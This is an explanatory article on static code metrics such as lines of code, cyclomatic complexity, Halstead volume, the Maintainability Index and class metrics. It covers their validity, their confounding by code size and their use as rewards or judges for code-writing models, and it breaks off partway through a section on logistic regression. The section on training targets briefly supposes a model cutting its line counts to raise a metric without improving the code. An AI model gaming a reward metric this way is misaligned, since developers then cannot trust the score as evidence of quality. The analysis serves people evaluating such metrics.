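# Static code metrics as feedback for AI coders: what they measure and whether they can serve as rewards or judges

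## What static code metrics are and how a measurement is validated

A static code metric is a number that a tool computes from the text of a program without running it. The simplest is lines of code (LOC), a count of source lines. Other metrics count the branches in a function, the links between parts of a program, or the warnings from a linter (a tool that checks code against a list of rules). Software engineers have used these metrics since at least the 1970s, mostly to estimate effort and to decide which files to inspect more closely. Developers of language models that write code now also use them to compute part of the training reward, to choose among candidate programs, and to grade the result.

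Tests already do much of that grading. A test runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the output with the right answer, so it catches wrong answers and little else. Take two Python functions that price a cinema ticket:

```python
DISCOUNT = {"student": 0.20, "senior": 0.15, "staff": 0.30}

def ticket_price(base, customer):
    return base * (1 - DISCOUNT.get(customer, 0))
```

```python
def f(b, c):
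    if c == "student":
        x = b - b * 0.20
        return x
    elif c == "senior":
        x = b - b * 0.15
        return x
    elif c == "staff":
        x = b - b * 0.30
        return x
    else:
        return b
```

Both functions return the same prices, so both pass the same tests. A programmer would still rather maintain `ticket_price`. If the cinema starts rounding every price to whole cents, the programmer has to edit one line of `ticket_price` but four lines of `f`, and missing one of the four would cause a bug.

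A programmer can see this in a few seconds for one program, but can't check every program a model writes. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) ran static analysis tools on 65,663 Python programs that 73 models had written for LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest-style problems. At five minutes a program, a human reviewer would need about 5,500 hours to read them all, and a training run can produce far more code, which is why people want an automatic measure. The paper found systematic differences between models that correctness alone did not capture, most clearly in maintainability. But it measured maintainability with the tools themselves (Pylint, Radon and SonarQube), so these are differences in tool output, and they don't establish whether a programmer would find one model's code easier to maintain.

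### From source text to a claim

*Teaching Software Metrology* (Ralph, Kuutila and colleagues, 2024), a textbook chapter on measurement, distinguishes three terms. A metric is a procedure for assigning a number, a measure is the number, and an instrument is the tool that assigns it. Getting from a program's text to the statement "this code is maintainable" takes several decisions, and each can be wrong.

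The tool first counts lines. If it skips blank ones, `f` has twelve lines and the tidier version has three. The count depends on how "line" and "code" are defined, a problem Kaner and Bond (2004) raise in *Software Engineering Metrics*. Stein, Etzkorn and colleagues (2004), in *A New Suite of Metrics for Object-Oriented Software*, give the example of a C++ if/else statement that takes six lines to set a variable to true or false, which a single assignment can do in one. The if/else version is six times as long when measured in lines, but twice as long when measured in semicolons, another common way to count.

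Tools can also give different values for a metric with the same name. In *Assessing the Construct Validity of Object-Oriented, Class-Level Code Quality Metrics*, Arif, Kuutila and Ralph (2026) ran three tools on Apache Maven, a large open-source Java project. For depth of inheritance tree, which counts the levels of ancestors above a class, one tool's values correlated at only 0.27 and 0.33 with those from the other two.

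Someone then turns the counts into a score by choosing a cutoff, averaging them, or weighting one against another. A rule that calls any method over 80 lines "long" is clear, but Ralph and colleagues observe that the choice of 80 is a value judgement, as is the decision to leave out comments. An average can hide a complex method. If a class has nine trivial methods with a cyclomatic complexity of 1 (roughly, the number of decision points plus one) and one tangled method with a complexity of 31, its average is 4, which looks healthy.

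The last step, from score to claim, needs an argument based on some model of why the metric should change when quality changes. Kaner and Bond give the absurd example of a teacher who grades students by how close they sit to the lectern, with 100 for front and centre and 0 for the far corner. The rule is definite and anyone can apply it, but nothing connects the seat to the quality of the student's work.

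The IEEE, an engineers' association, presumed in its Standard 1061 that "direct" metrics, those that depend on no other attribute, were valid, and asked for validation only of the rest. Fenton and Pfleeger's textbook on software metrics listed lines of code as a direct measure of the length of code. Kaner and Bond reject the exemption. They show that the standard's own example, mean time to failure as a direct measure of reliability, varies with who uses the program, for how many hours a day, and what the user counts as a failure. They add that people rarely want such numbers for their own sake. A manager who counts programmer-months wants to know about effort or difficulty, and so, surely, does one who counts lines.

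### Construct validity and its parts

Maintainability cannot be measured directly, so researchers choose indicators to stand for it. *Improving the Reporting of Threats to Construct Validity* (Sjøberg and Bergersen, 2023) calls a concept represented by such indicators a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the quality that its users take it to capture. *Construct Validity in Software Engineering* (Sjøberg and Bergersen, 2021) frames this as a question of whether results at the level of operations justify a claim at the level of concepts. A number is therefore valid only as a measure of a particular quality. LOC, for example, may be a good measure of a class's size without being a good measure of how hard the class is to maintain.

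*Making Software Metrics Useful* (Tempero and Ralph, 2026) begins with the representation condition, which requires a metric to rank any two things in the same order as a direct comparison would. The paper's example is a gardener who notices that rocky gardens are harder to manage and decides to measure garden quality by counting rocks. Some rocks are harmless and some improve the soil, so a garden with fewer rocks is not always better. Lines of code (LOC) fails the same condition as a measure of maintainability, because a programmer can squeeze a clear ten-line function into two unreadable lines.

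A metric that fails that condition may still be useful as one indicator among several, and researchers then look at four kinds of evidence.

Content validity is how fully a metric covers the concept it is meant to measure. LOC shows that `f` is longer than `ticket_price`, but it does not reflect the names, the repeated formula or the missing table of discounts. Sjøberg and Bergersen call this kind of gap underrepresentation. They list two other threats to content validity: a vague definition of the concept, and bias, where the indicators systematically misrepresent it.

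Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same thing. Arif and colleagues tested it with factor analysis, which groups metrics that rise and fall together and treats each group as reflecting one underlying quality. On 1,279 classes from Maven, LOC from each of the three tools had a loading of 0.98 or 0.99 on the size group (a loading near 1 means the metric follows the group almost exactly). Counts of methods followed it more loosely, at 0.66 and 0.68. LOC therefore does well as a measure of size. Near-copies of a metric agree easily, though, which is why Ralph and colleagues warn against measuring size with five variants of LOC. *Psychometrics in Behavioral Software Engineering* (2020) points out that agreement with an established instrument is also weak evidence if that instrument is itself poor. To support LOC as a measure of maintainability, a researcher would want it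 to agree with something quite different, such as reviewers' ratings or the time a change takes.

A metric has discriminant validity if it is distinct from measures of other qualities, and size makes this hard to establish for code metrics. Ralph and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that the lowest correlation between two metrics of the same quality should exceed the highest correlation between metrics of different qualities. LOC cannot measure maintainability as something distinct from size, because it is a measure of size. A less obvious case is LCOM2, a well-known metric meant to show how far the parts of a class fail to belong together. In the Maven data, it grouped with the size metrics instead.

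Arif and colleagues started with 63 class-level metrics and checked the grouping they found in Maven on 22 other open-source Java projects. They concluded that 24 metrics measure what they should. Of the rest, ten belonged to no group, ten belonged to the wrong one, ten had weak loadings in the second round, and nine were so nearly identical to others that the method could not handle them. This is the most thorough test of its kind so far, but it covers only one language and three tools, and it leaves out complexity because tools compute it for methods, not classes. It also does not include any outside outcome, such as defects or repair time.

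A metric has predictive validity if it predicts the outcomes it should. A measure of maintainability, for example, should predict how long changes take. Lines of code (LOC) may well do this, since a longer file gives a maintainer more to read. But a metric can also predict an outcome only because both grow with the size of the code, a problem called size confounding. Successful prediction therefore doesn't show that a metric measures something separate from size.

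The result of a validation also depends on which outcome the metric is compared with. In *Apples, Oranges, and Software Engineering*, Wyrich, Muñoz Barón and Bogner (2024) describe testing an understandability metric against about 24,000 human evaluations of 427 code snippets from ten earlier studies. The metric correlated with the time people needed and with their ratings, but less well with whether they answered questions about the code correctly or with physiological signals such as brain activity. Each of these outcomes was used as a measure of comprehension in at least one study.

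Tempero and Ralph conclude that searching for a single best metric is a mistake. They want researchers to combine several indicators, each for a different facet, using factor analysis or a similar method, as psychologists do with questionnaires. *Construct Validity in Software Engineering Research and Software Metrics* (Ralph and Tempero, 2018) had already discussed how to establish that such indicators belong together. But if the indicators correlate mainly because they all reflect code size, the combined score will also measure size.

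Validation in practice lags behind the theory. Sjøberg and Bergersen read 83 articles from leading software engineering journals that reported experiments with human participants. Of the 36 that defined construct validity, 24 did not follow their own definition. The articles were not specifically about code metrics, but there is little sign that metrics research is stricter. *Software Metrics Validation Criteria*, by Meneely, Smith and Williams, found 47 different criteria for a valid metric in 20 papers, some of which conflict.

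### What counts as a defect, and what as maintainable

A test of whether a metric predicts an outcome is only as reliable as the record of that outcome. The defect studies usually build this record from data that developers produce in their ordinary work. Researchers collect bug reports from a project's issue tracker, search the version history for the change that fixed each bug, and attribute the defect to the files that the change touched.

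A defect in this sense is a fault that somebody noticed, reported and repaired. Meneely and colleagues distinguish a fault, an incorrect step or definition in the program, from a failure, when the program does not do what it should. A fault can remain in the code for years without causing a failure. Ralph and colleagues compare a definition of a bug as a request for corrective maintenance with the IEEE's definition of it as an error or defect in the software. The two can give different totals for the same system because the IEEE definition does not mention requests. Users and developers also disagree about what counts as a bug. A user may consider a confusing error message a bug while the developer who wrote it considers it intended behaviour.

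Defect records are also distorted in other ways. Code that nobody runs collects no bug reports. Kaner and Bond point out that people drop reports as duplicates, as user errors or as too minor, and that different people drop different ones. A bug that takes five minutes to fix counts the same as one that takes a week to track down. A fix may also change files that were never at fault. Contest solutions like those in the study by Huang and colleagues have no users and so no defect history, so test failures are the nearest substitute.

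Many researchers take their definition of maintainability from ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard whose 2023 edition lists it as one of nine characteristics of software quality. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of techniques for improving AI-written code, uses two components of maintainability: analysability, how easily someone can work out what the code does and where a problem lies, and modifiability, how easily someone can change it without breaking it. In source code, the review takes these to cover naming, structure, complexity, code smells (patterns such as very long methods that are thought to make change harder), idiomatic style and documentation.

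Ralph and colleagues note that the usual definition makes maintainability a joint property of a system and its maintainer, so the same file can be easy for its author to change and hard for a newcomer. Studies measure maintainability in several ways. Hours spent on a set task come closest to measuring it directly, but they vary with the programmer and the task. The amount of later change to a file is easy to extract from version history, but a file may change often because customers keep asking for new features, and a bad file may stay untouched because developers are afraid to change it. Expert ratings depend on which experts are asked. Some studies use an index that a tool computes from the code itself, which is circular because it validates one static metric against another.

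### Rewards, judges and three uses of a metric

Reinforcement learning trains a model over many rounds. The model writes a program, a procedure gives it a numerical score called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights to make high-scoring kinds of program more likely. For code, the reward often depends on passing tests, and a developer can add a static metric to it.

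A judge is any procedure that scores or ranks finished code, such as a metric or a second language model. A developer might generate ten solutions and keep the one the judge ranks highest, or compare two models by their average scores. Judging does not change the weights of the model that wrote the code unless the developer uses the judge's score as a reward to train it.

Meneely and colleagues advise researchers to choose validation criteria that fit a metric's intended use. Three uses matter for code metrics, and each requires different evidence.

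A team that wants to locate risky code needs a ranking that works in its own project. The ranking is validated by checking whether the files at the top later had more defects than the rest. Size confounding does limited harm here, because a large file with many defects is still worth reading. But LOC is trivial to compute, so a more elaborate metric has to find more defects than sorting by LOC does for the same amount of code read.

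To judge which of two models writes more maintainable code, a developer needs a metric that covers most of what maintainability means and does not simply penalise length. A metric that identifies the troublesome files in one company's Java code may still rank two models wrongly, for instance when one writes longer programs because it checks for bad input.

A training target needs a different kind of evidence, because training changes the code in order to change the number. For any metric that people work to improve, Kaner and Bond ask whether a 20 per cent gain in the measurement will bring a 20 per cent gain in what it is meant to measure. They cite cases in which a work group improved its figures while the underlying performance stayed the same or got worse. Similarly, a model that learns to turn every six-line if/else into a single assignment cuts its LOC sharply but may improve nothing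 else. Correlations in code that people wrote without targeting the metric cannot show whether training on it improves quality. Testing that requires an experiment in which researchers train a model on the metric and then assess its code with a held-out measure of quality, one that the training did not optimise, such as the time programmers need to make a change.

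## Complexity counts and their dependence on code size

Size confounding is a particular worry with the oldest metrics, because they count things that longer programs nearly always contain more of. Four are still common: lines of code, cyclomatic complexity, Halstead volume, and the Maintainability Index, which combines the other three into one score. The function `f` from the cinema example is short enough that we can calculate all four by hand.

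### Four numbers for one function

Not counting blank lines, `f` has 12 lines, as before. Landman, Serebrenik and colleagues (2016) exclude both blank lines and comments in *Empirical analysis of the relationship between CC and SLOC*.

McCabe (1976), in *A Complexity Measure*, introduced cyclomatic complexity because limits on length did not keep programs testable. IBM limited modules to 50 lines at the time, and the engineering firm TRW to two pages. But 50 lines can hold 25 IF statements in a row. Each one doubles the number of routes through the program, which gives up to 33.5 million. McCabe instead draws a program as a graph. Each node is a block of code that runs straight through, and each edge is a possible step from one block to another. The complexity is

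```
v = e − n + 2p
```

where e is the number of edges, n the number of nodes and p the number of separate routines. The graph of `f` has eight nodes: three conditions, the four blocks they lead to, and an exit. Ten edges connect them, so v = 10 − 8 + 2 = 4. This is the size of the smallest set of paths that can be combined to produce every other path. McCabe also proved a shortcut for programs without irregular jumps, which is to count the conditions and add one. `f` has three conditions, so the answer is again 4. McCabe had programmers split or rewrite any module above 10, a limit the paper calls "reasonable, but not magical", and made an exception for long case statements.

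Maurice Halstead's volume, from the 1977 book *Elements of Software Science*, treats a program as a string of tokens. Operators are the keywords and symbols that do something, such as `return` or `*`, and operands are the names and constants they act on. For a program with N tokens in total and n different ones,

```
V = N × log₂ n
```

Halstead volume is the number of bits needed to write a program by picking each of its N tokens from a list of the n distinct ones. If punctuation such as brackets, commas and colons is left out, `f` has 21 operators and 25 operands, so N is 46. Of these tokens, 19 are distinct, so the volume is 46 × log₂ 19, or about 195. A tool that also counts brackets would report a higher figure.

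Oman and Hagemeister proposed the Maintainability Index in 1992. They combined lines of code, cyclomatic complexity, Halstead volume and the share of comments, and set the constants using large projects at Hewlett-Packard, as Borg, Ezzouhri and Tornhill (2024), in *Ghost Echoes Revealed*, recount. Microsoft dropped the comments term for Visual Studio, its programming environment. Microsoft's *Maintainability Index Range and Meaning* (2007) gives the formula, in which HV is Halstead volume, CC is cyclomatic complexity and ln is the natural logarithm:

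```
MI = max(0, (171 − 5.2 ln HV − 0.23 CC − 16.2 ln LOC) × 100/171)
```

For `f`, the volume term takes away 27.4 points, the complexity term 0.9 and the line term 40.3. That leaves 102.4 out of 171, or 60 on the scale from 0 to 100. The tidier version does better on every count:

| Metric | `f` | `ticket_price` and its discount table |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 12 | 3 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 4 | 1 |
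| Halstead volume | 195 | 88 |
| Maintainability Index | 60 | 76 |

A programmer would agree with that ranking, but `ticket_price` ranks better almost entirely because it is shorter. Of the 16 points between the two index scores, 13 come from the line count, 2.4 from the volume, and 0.4 from having one path instead of four.

### What moves the Maintainability Index

Halving a function's line count, with the other terms fixed, adds 16.2 × ln 2, or 11.2 points before rescaling. Removing one decision point adds 0.23. Halving the lines therefore raises the score as much as removing about 49 decision points, whatever the function's length. Hardly any function has that many decision points; of the 17.6 million Java methods that Landman and colleagues measured, 97 per cent were within McCabe's limit of 10.

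The other terms rarely stay fixed when a programmer really simplifies a function, since shorter code usually has fewer tokens too. Halving the volume adds another 3.6 points. They do stay fixed when someone only changes the layout. Python accepts this version of `f`:

```python
def f(b, c):
    if c == "student": x = b - b * 0.20; return x
    elif c == "senior": x = b - b * 0.15; return x
    elif c == "staff": x = b - b * 0.30; return x
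    else: return b
```

Putting the same conditions, operators and operands on five lines raises the index from 60 to 68 without making the code easier to maintain. The index rises only if the tool counts physical lines. Microsoft's current documentation, *Code metrics values*, describes one count of source lines, including blank ones, and another that approximates the number of executable operations. Changing the layout affects only the first count.

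The small weight on complexity also matters for long functions, where one might most want to tell tangled code from code that is merely long. Landman and colleagues found that Java methods of 100 lines mostly have a complexity between 1 and 40. Raising complexity from 1 to 40 lowers the score by 5.2 points out of 100, while going from 100 lines to 200 lowers it by 6.6, even if nothing else changes. So, given the same volume, 200 lines with no branches score worse than 100 lines with 39 decisions.

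Microsoft's colour thresholds would also hardly distinguish one ordinary method from another. The original index ran from 171 down to unlimited negative numbers. Microsoft treated everything below zero as zero, because differences among very bad scores were not useful, and rescaled the rest. Scores from 20 to 100 are green, 10 to 19 yellow and 0 to 9 red. Microsoft set these limits cautiously, to flag only very suspicious code. Suppose a method has as much volume per line as `f` and the average number of decisions that Landman and colleagues found in Java methods of its length. By a rough calculation, it would stay green until it was a little over 200 lines long. Since 99.9 per cent of the Java methods had 230 lines or fewer, nearly all of them would be green.

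Borg and colleagues compared the index with a plain line count on 304 Java files from five open-source projects. At least three professional developers had rated each file's maintainability. The comparison used the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a metric ranks a randomly chosen unmaintainable file as worse than a randomly chosen maintainable one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The line count scored 0.95 and Microsoft's index 0.89. The logarithm of the line count, which the index uses, ranks files in the same order as the line count itself. The index's other two terms must therefore have made it worse, unless the loss came from the way the plugin computed the index for whole files.

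Two of the paper's three authors work for CodeScene, which sells a rival score, and the third had been an intern there. They had an interest in the index performing badly, but less interest in line count performing well. File size may also have influenced the developers' judgements, since someone who opens a very long file may mark it down before reading much of it. The result gives no reason to prefer the index to a line count, but it does not show that line count measures maintainability.

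### Holding size fixed

Size is part of the formula for the index, and Halstead volume is a count of tokens multiplied by a factor that changes slowly. *Effects of measurements on correlations of software code metrics* (Al Mamun, Berger and Hansson, 2019) cites a correlation of 0.885 between volume and LOC, which Henry and Selig found in Pascal code. Cyclomatic complexity, by contrast, is defined so that adding or deleting statements without branches leaves it unchanged, as McCabe stressed. A thousand lines in a straight sequence still have a complexity of 1.

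Real functions still tend to gain branches as they get longer, so complexity can correlate with size in practice. McCabe's own evidence does not separate the two. A project team supplied 24 Fortran subroutines it had found troublesome, some with complexities as high as 64, and McCabe reported that the ranking by complexity closely matched the team's ranking by reliability. He gave no coefficient and did not report how well a ranking by length would have matched. Shape of Code's *Halstead & McCabe metrics* (2023), a post on a blog about evidence in software engineering, claims that in study after study both metrics predict no better than a line count.

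The usual check is partial correlation, which estimates how strongly complexity and defects would correlate among functions of the same size. The calculation uses the ordinary correlations of complexity with defects (r_cd), complexity with size (r_cs) and size with defects (r_sd).

```
r_cd·s = (r_cd − r_cs × r_sd) / √((1 − r_cs²) × (1 − r_sd²))
```

The numerator subtracts the correlation that size alone would produce, and the denominator rescales the result to allow for the variation that size already explains.

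Suppose complexity correlates at 0.45 with defects and 0.9 with size, and size correlates at 0.5 with defects. Because 0.9 × 0.5 is also 0.45, the numerator of the partial correlation is zero, so complexity adds nothing to what size already predicts. If complexity instead correlated with defects at 0.50, as size does, the numerator would be 0.05 and the denominator √(0.19 × 0.75), or about 0.38. The partial correlation would be about 0.13. Its square is less than 0.02, so complexity would account for less than 2 per cent of the variation in defects that size leaves unexplained.

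The method assumes linear relationships, but defect counts pile up at zero and have a long tail. It removes the effect of size only as far as LOC captures it. It may also remove some of the effect of complexity. If extra branches make a function longer, and the added length causes mistakes, holding size fixed hides that part of the harm. Tahir and Xiao (2021) consider the true effect of class size on the relationship between class metrics and defects unsettled, and note that few researchers have examined its indirect effect. Wilson (2011), in *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-Oriented Metrics*, reports that El Emam and colleagues complained in 2001 that validations of class metrics did not control for size at all.

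Dividing a metric by the number of lines doesn't remove the effect of size. Landman and colleagues fitted a straight line to their Java methods and got a complexity of 0.92 plus 0.15 for each line of code. By that formula, a three-line method has 0.46 units of complexity per line and a 100-line method has 0.16. The short method appears almost three times as dense, although both are exactly average for their length. The blog Shape of Code makes the same criticism of a paper that divided the Halstead and McCabe metrics by LOC and described as surprising that the results still correlated with LOC. According to the blog, a suitable non-linear adjustment removes the correlation.

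### The case that complexity is size under another name

*A critique of cyclomatic complexity as a software metric* (Shepperd, 1988) faults McCabe's metric on both theoretical and empirical grounds. The metric gives every decision the same weight regardless of nesting depth (Cognitive Complexity, a later metric, adds a penalty for nesting). It also counts an `if` the same with or without an `else` branch.

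More seriously, the total complexity of a program can rise when a programmer improves it, because every new routine adds one to the total. Suppose someone moves the repeated discount formula in `f` into a small helper function. Any later change to the formula then takes one edit instead of three, but the total complexity goes up from 4 to 5. Moving repeated code into a routine lowers the total only if that code contains decisions. Shepperd cites a study by Evangelist in which only two of 26 well-known rules of good programming style always reduced the metric.

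The metric's link with testing is also weaker than it looks. Shepperd describes an argument by Humphreys that replacing a chain of conditions with a table cuts the complexity sharply but leaves the testing much the same. `ticket_price` uses such a table, so its complexity is 1, but a careful tester would still try a student, a senior, a member of staff and an ordinary customer, the same four cases that `f` needs.

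Shepperd then reviewed the published attempts at validation. Cyclomatic complexity was inconsistent at predicting errors, development time and how well programmers recalled code, and in more than a third of the studies a plain line count did better. Basili and Perricone found fewer errors per thousand lines in more complex modules. That may partly result from dividing by size, and Shepperd notes that researchers disagreed about whether error density was a fair measure. The main exception was a study of 165 Unix procedures, in which complexity correlated strongly with errors, but the study seems to have included only procedures that had errors.

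The most consistent result was the correlation between complexity and lines of code (LOC). Shepperd concluded that for a large class of software, complexity was "no more than a proxy" for a line count. The evidence was thin by present standards, with several of the experiments using programs of under 300 lines. Shepperd also warned that skewed data inflate correlations, which applies equally to the correlation between complexity and LOC.

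*Defect patterns and software metric correlations in a mature ubiquitous system* (Hopkins and Hatton, 2019) reports a similar result from a much larger data set, the NAG Fortran library. This widely used collection of mathematical routines has defect records covering about 30 years. Hopkins and Hatton measured 17 properties of each of its 3,659 routines. Complexity rose by about one decision for every four executable lines, and the two metrics were so closely correlated that either could substitute for the other. The adjusted R² was 0.925, where 1 would mean that the fitted line accounts for all the variation. Hopkins and Hatton compare the two metrics to slightly noisy temperature readings in Fahrenheit and Centigrade.

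They forced the fitted line through zero, so their R² of 0.925 is not comparable with an ordinary R² from another study. R² normally compares a fitted line with guessing the average every time. Without an intercept, the R software they used compares it with guessing zero, which is much easier to beat. The relationship in the NAG library is still clearly strong.

Other researchers have extended the suspicion to code metrics in general. According to Al Mamun and colleagues, Gil and Lalouche reported in 2017 that size confounds the association between other metrics and how often code changes, which agrees with earlier work by Zhou and colleagues. In doctoral work presented the same year, Lalouche (2017) reduced a large set of metrics to a few independent components, such as size, coupling and complexity, and checked whether the same components appeared elsewhere. Only size was consistent between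 projects, or even between versions of one project. Lalouche argues that an unreliable feature cannot be valid. This finding is hard to reconcile with that of Arif and colleagues, who accepted 24 class metrics after checking 22 further projects. The two studies used different statistical methods, and Arif and colleagues left complexity out, so their result does not show that complexity is consistent across projects.

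### The case that complexity is more than size

Landman and colleagues tested the claim of redundancy on far more code than earlier studies had. They collected 33 earlier studies that reported a relationship between cyclomatic complexity and line counts. Where those studies measured single routines without transforming the data, R² was typically between 0.51 and 0.96. They then measured 17.6 million methods from open-source Java projects and 6.3 million C functions from Gentoo Linux packages. R² was 0.40 for Java and 0.44 for C, equivalent to correlations of about 0.63 and 0.66.

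A *Corrigendum* (2017) corrects mistakes found during the preparation of Landman's doctoral thesis. The R² for C should have been 0.43, and other C figures were off by at most 0.01. A bug had also misplaced the fitted lines for the logarithmic data. The original paper had cited these lines' poor fit to the larger files as one reason to distrust the high correlations on logarithmic scales, and that reason no longer holds. The *Corrigendum* states that none of the errors changes the paper's conclusions, and the main result, on untransformed data, is nearly the same.

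The answer depends heavily on how one does the calculation:

| Data used by Landman and colleagues | R², Java | R², C |
|---|---|---|
| Single methods or functions | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Single methods or functions, without the longest 0.1 per cent | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Single methods or functions, logarithmic scales | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Totals of all methods or functions in a file | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Totals of all methods or functions in a file, logarithmic scales | 0.90 | 0.90 |

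The low R² values are due in large part to a few extremely long methods. Leaving out the longest 0.1% of Java methods raises R² from 0.40 to 0.59. Landman and colleagues read ten of the longest Java methods and found that five were clearly generated by tools. They kept such methods in the analysis because the other five were not, which is defensible, but complexity and size are probably more closely related in hand-written code of ordinary length than the 0.40 suggests.

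Their stronger argument is that methods of similar length can differ widely in complexity. Half of all the Java methods had three lines or fewer and about two thirds had no branches, so for most methods complexity adds no information beyond the line count. But line count predicts complexity less well in longer methods. R² was 0.30 among methods of at least 20 lines (the longest tenth) and 0.21 among those of at least 77 lines (the longest hundredth). A reviewer therefore cannot tell from the line count whether a 100-line method is a plain list of assignments or contains many conditions.

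The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The NAG routines all do numerical work in one language, so a steady rate of one decision every four lines is plausible there. Shepperd had already reported a suggestion that some software consists mainly of decisions and some mainly of calculation, and that complexity would follow LOC closely only in the first kind. Thousands of unrelated Java and C projects contain both kinds, so a team could find that complexity is almost perfectly redundant with LOC in its own code without contradicting Landman and colleagues.

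### Why totals correlate more strongly

Landman and colleagues attribute many of the high correlations between complexity and code size in earlier work to summing complexity across routines. McCabe defined complexity for a single routine's graph, but researchers and tools often add up the values for a whole file, class or system. A file with more methods has more lines and a higher total complexity, because even the simplest method contributes 1.

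This can create a correlation between length and complexity across files even when there is none across methods. Suppose methods are either 5 or 15 lines long and have a complexity of either 1 or 5, with no connection between the two. A file of 10 such methods has about 100 lines and a total complexity of about 30, while a file of 100 methods has about 1,000 lines and a total of about 300. Across files, lines and complexity rise almost in step because both totals depend mainly on the number of methods.

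In the Java data, R² rose from 0.40 for single methods to 0.73 for file totals. In C, R² for whole files was only 0.39, because C files contain varying amounts of code outside any function, such as type definitions, which adds lines but no complexity. Counting only lines inside functions raised R² to 0.70. Yu and colleagues found a correlation of nearly 1 for whole systems.

Averaging has a similar effect. According to Landman and colleagues, a 1984 study by Basili and Perricone found no correlation between the length and complexity of individual Fortran modules. Basili and Perricone then sorted the modules into five groups by size and averaged the complexity of each group. Across those five points, R² was 0.94. Averaging had removed the differences in complexity between modules of similar size, which a complexity metric is supposed to detect.

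Running totals also raise the correlations between metrics. If three successive changes add 50, 30 and 30 lines, the usual cumulative count goes 50, 80, 110, and most other totals rise with it. Al Mamun and colleagues measured 24 metrics in 11,874 revisions of 21 open-source Java projects. The cumulative metrics had an average rank correlation of 0.79 with one another, compared with 0.49 for the corresponding metrics measured separately for each change.

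A developer who scores AI-written code by its total complexity is mostly measuring how much code the model wrote. Complexity per function, or the highest value in a file, can better reflect differences in branching.

### Why a distinct metric may still predict nothing

Landman and colleagues conclude that complexity is not redundant with size. Their data contain no defects, repair times or ratings, so they did not test whether complexity predicts any of these. A metric can be distinct from size and still be useless. For example, the number of times the letter q appears in a program's variable names probably correlates only weakly with LOC, but nobody would expect it to help find bugs.

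The partial correlation between complexity and defects, controlling for size, changes if complexity correlates with size at 0.63, as in Java, instead of 0.9. Suppose size still correlates with defects at 0.5. If complexity correlates with defects at 0.45, the partial correlation rises from zero to 0.20. If complexity correlates with defects at only 0.32, the partial correlation is about zero, because size alone would produce that much correlation. A weaker correlation with size makes it easier for complexity to add information about defects, but only data on outcomes can show whether it does.

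Cyclomatic complexity predicted defects poorly in the NAG library. In separate regressions on the number of defects, it had an adjusted R² of 0.195, and executable lines had 0.200. The best of the 17 metrics was the number of declared variables a routine uses, at 0.253. Hopkins and Hatton call the metrics effectively useless as individual predictors. Applying the partial correlation formula to their figures gives a correlation of about 0.05 between complexity and defects with executable lines held fixed. Executable lines do little better with complexity held fixed, at about 0.09, as expected for two metrics that are nearly the same. The formula also works for regression lines forced through zero.

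That evidence comes from one library in one old language, with no record of how often anyone ran each routine. In a broader study, *Complexity metrics significance for defects*, Shah and Morisio compared 18 complexity metrics with the defects in 27,734 modules from 38 projects. They found no strong positive correlation in large, medium or small projects.

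## Predicting defects from class structure, size and change history

A branch count describes a single function, but defects can also come from how parts of a program depend on each other. Object-oriented code is usually organized into classes, which combine data with the functions (called methods) that work on it. Changing one class can break another that relies on it. In the early 1990s Shyam Chidamber and Chris Kemerer proposed six metrics for classes, and researchers have tried to predict defects with them ever since.

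### Six metrics for one class

The cinema's booking system might contain this class:

```python
class Booking(Order):
    def __init__(self, film, customer):
        self.film = film
        self.customer = customer
        self.seat = None

    def price(self):
        return self.film.price_for(self.customer)

    def reserve(self, hall):
        self.seat = hall.next_free()
        self.log(self.seat)
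```

Suppose `film` belongs to a class `Film` and `hall` to a class `Hall`. `Booking` inherits the method `log` from `Order`, which has no parent, and no other class uses `Booking`.

| Metric | What it counts | `Booking` |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted methods per class (WMC) | Methods in the class, often weighted by cyclomatic complexity | 3 |
| Depth of inheritance tree (DIT) | Steps from the class up to its most distant ancestor | 1 |
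| Number of children (NOC) | Classes that inherit from it | 0 |
| Coupling between objects (CBO) | Other classes that it uses or that use it | 3 |
| Response for a class (RFC) | Its own methods plus the methods they call directly | 6 |
| Lack of cohesion in methods (LCOM) | Pairs of methods that share no data, minus pairs that share some; zero if negative | 0 |

One pair of methods, `price` and `reserve`, shares no data, while the constructor `__init__` shares some with each of them, making two pairs that do. LCOM subtracts the second count from the first, which gives 1 − 2 = −1, and negative results are set to 0.

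The theory behind such metrics, as El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel describe it, is that a class with many links, a long line of ancestors or unrelated methods puts a heavier mental load on the people who work on it, which leads them to make more mistakes. But some of the six metrics also rise whenever a class gets longer. Each new method adds at least 1 to both WMC and RFC, along with a few lines of code. LCOM can grow faster still because it is based on pairs of methods, and 3 methods make 3 pairs while 30 make 435. That may be why LCOM2, a metric of this kind, grouped with the size metrics in the Maven data of Arif and colleagues.

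Basili, Briand and Melo published the best-known early evidence for the six metrics in 1996, using data from eight student-written systems. According to El Emam and colleagues, inheritance depth, number of children, coupling and response set were each associated with faults at p < 0.0001. The evidence for WMC was weaker, at p = 0.06. Classes with more children had fewer faults, perhaps because developers take more care over classes that many others depend on.

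Later results were less consistent. When Briand and colleagues analysed the same student systems, classes deeper in the inheritance tree were more likely to be faulty. In an industrial system they found the opposite, and explained that its developers had deliberately put most of the functionality near the top of the tree. Coupling predicted faults in only some systems. Only WMC and RFC did well in every study El Emam and colleagues reviewed, and these are also the metrics that grow most directly with the length of a class.

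### What happened when size entered the model

None of those validations had controlled for class size. El Emam and colleagues did so in a study released in 1999 and published in a journal in 2001. They examined 174 classes, which fourteen programmers had worked on, from a C++ telecommunications framework that companies were reusing in commercial switching software. Developers had traced failures reported by users to 192 faults in 70 of the classes. El Emam and colleagues recorded whether each class had at least one such fault. Faults found this way are a better record than faults found in testing, which depend on how hard the testers looked, but the measure ignores severity, so a fault that crashes a network counts the same as one that misreads an address.

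The researchers used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome:

```
P(fault) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁ × metric + b₂ × LOC))
```

They fitted the model for each metric twice, first without the LOC term and then with it, and left comments out of the line count. They reported each effect as an odds ratio, which is the factor by which the odds of a fault change when the metric rises by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between classes. The odds are the probability that a class has a fault divided by the probability that it doesn't. A ratio of 1 means no association.

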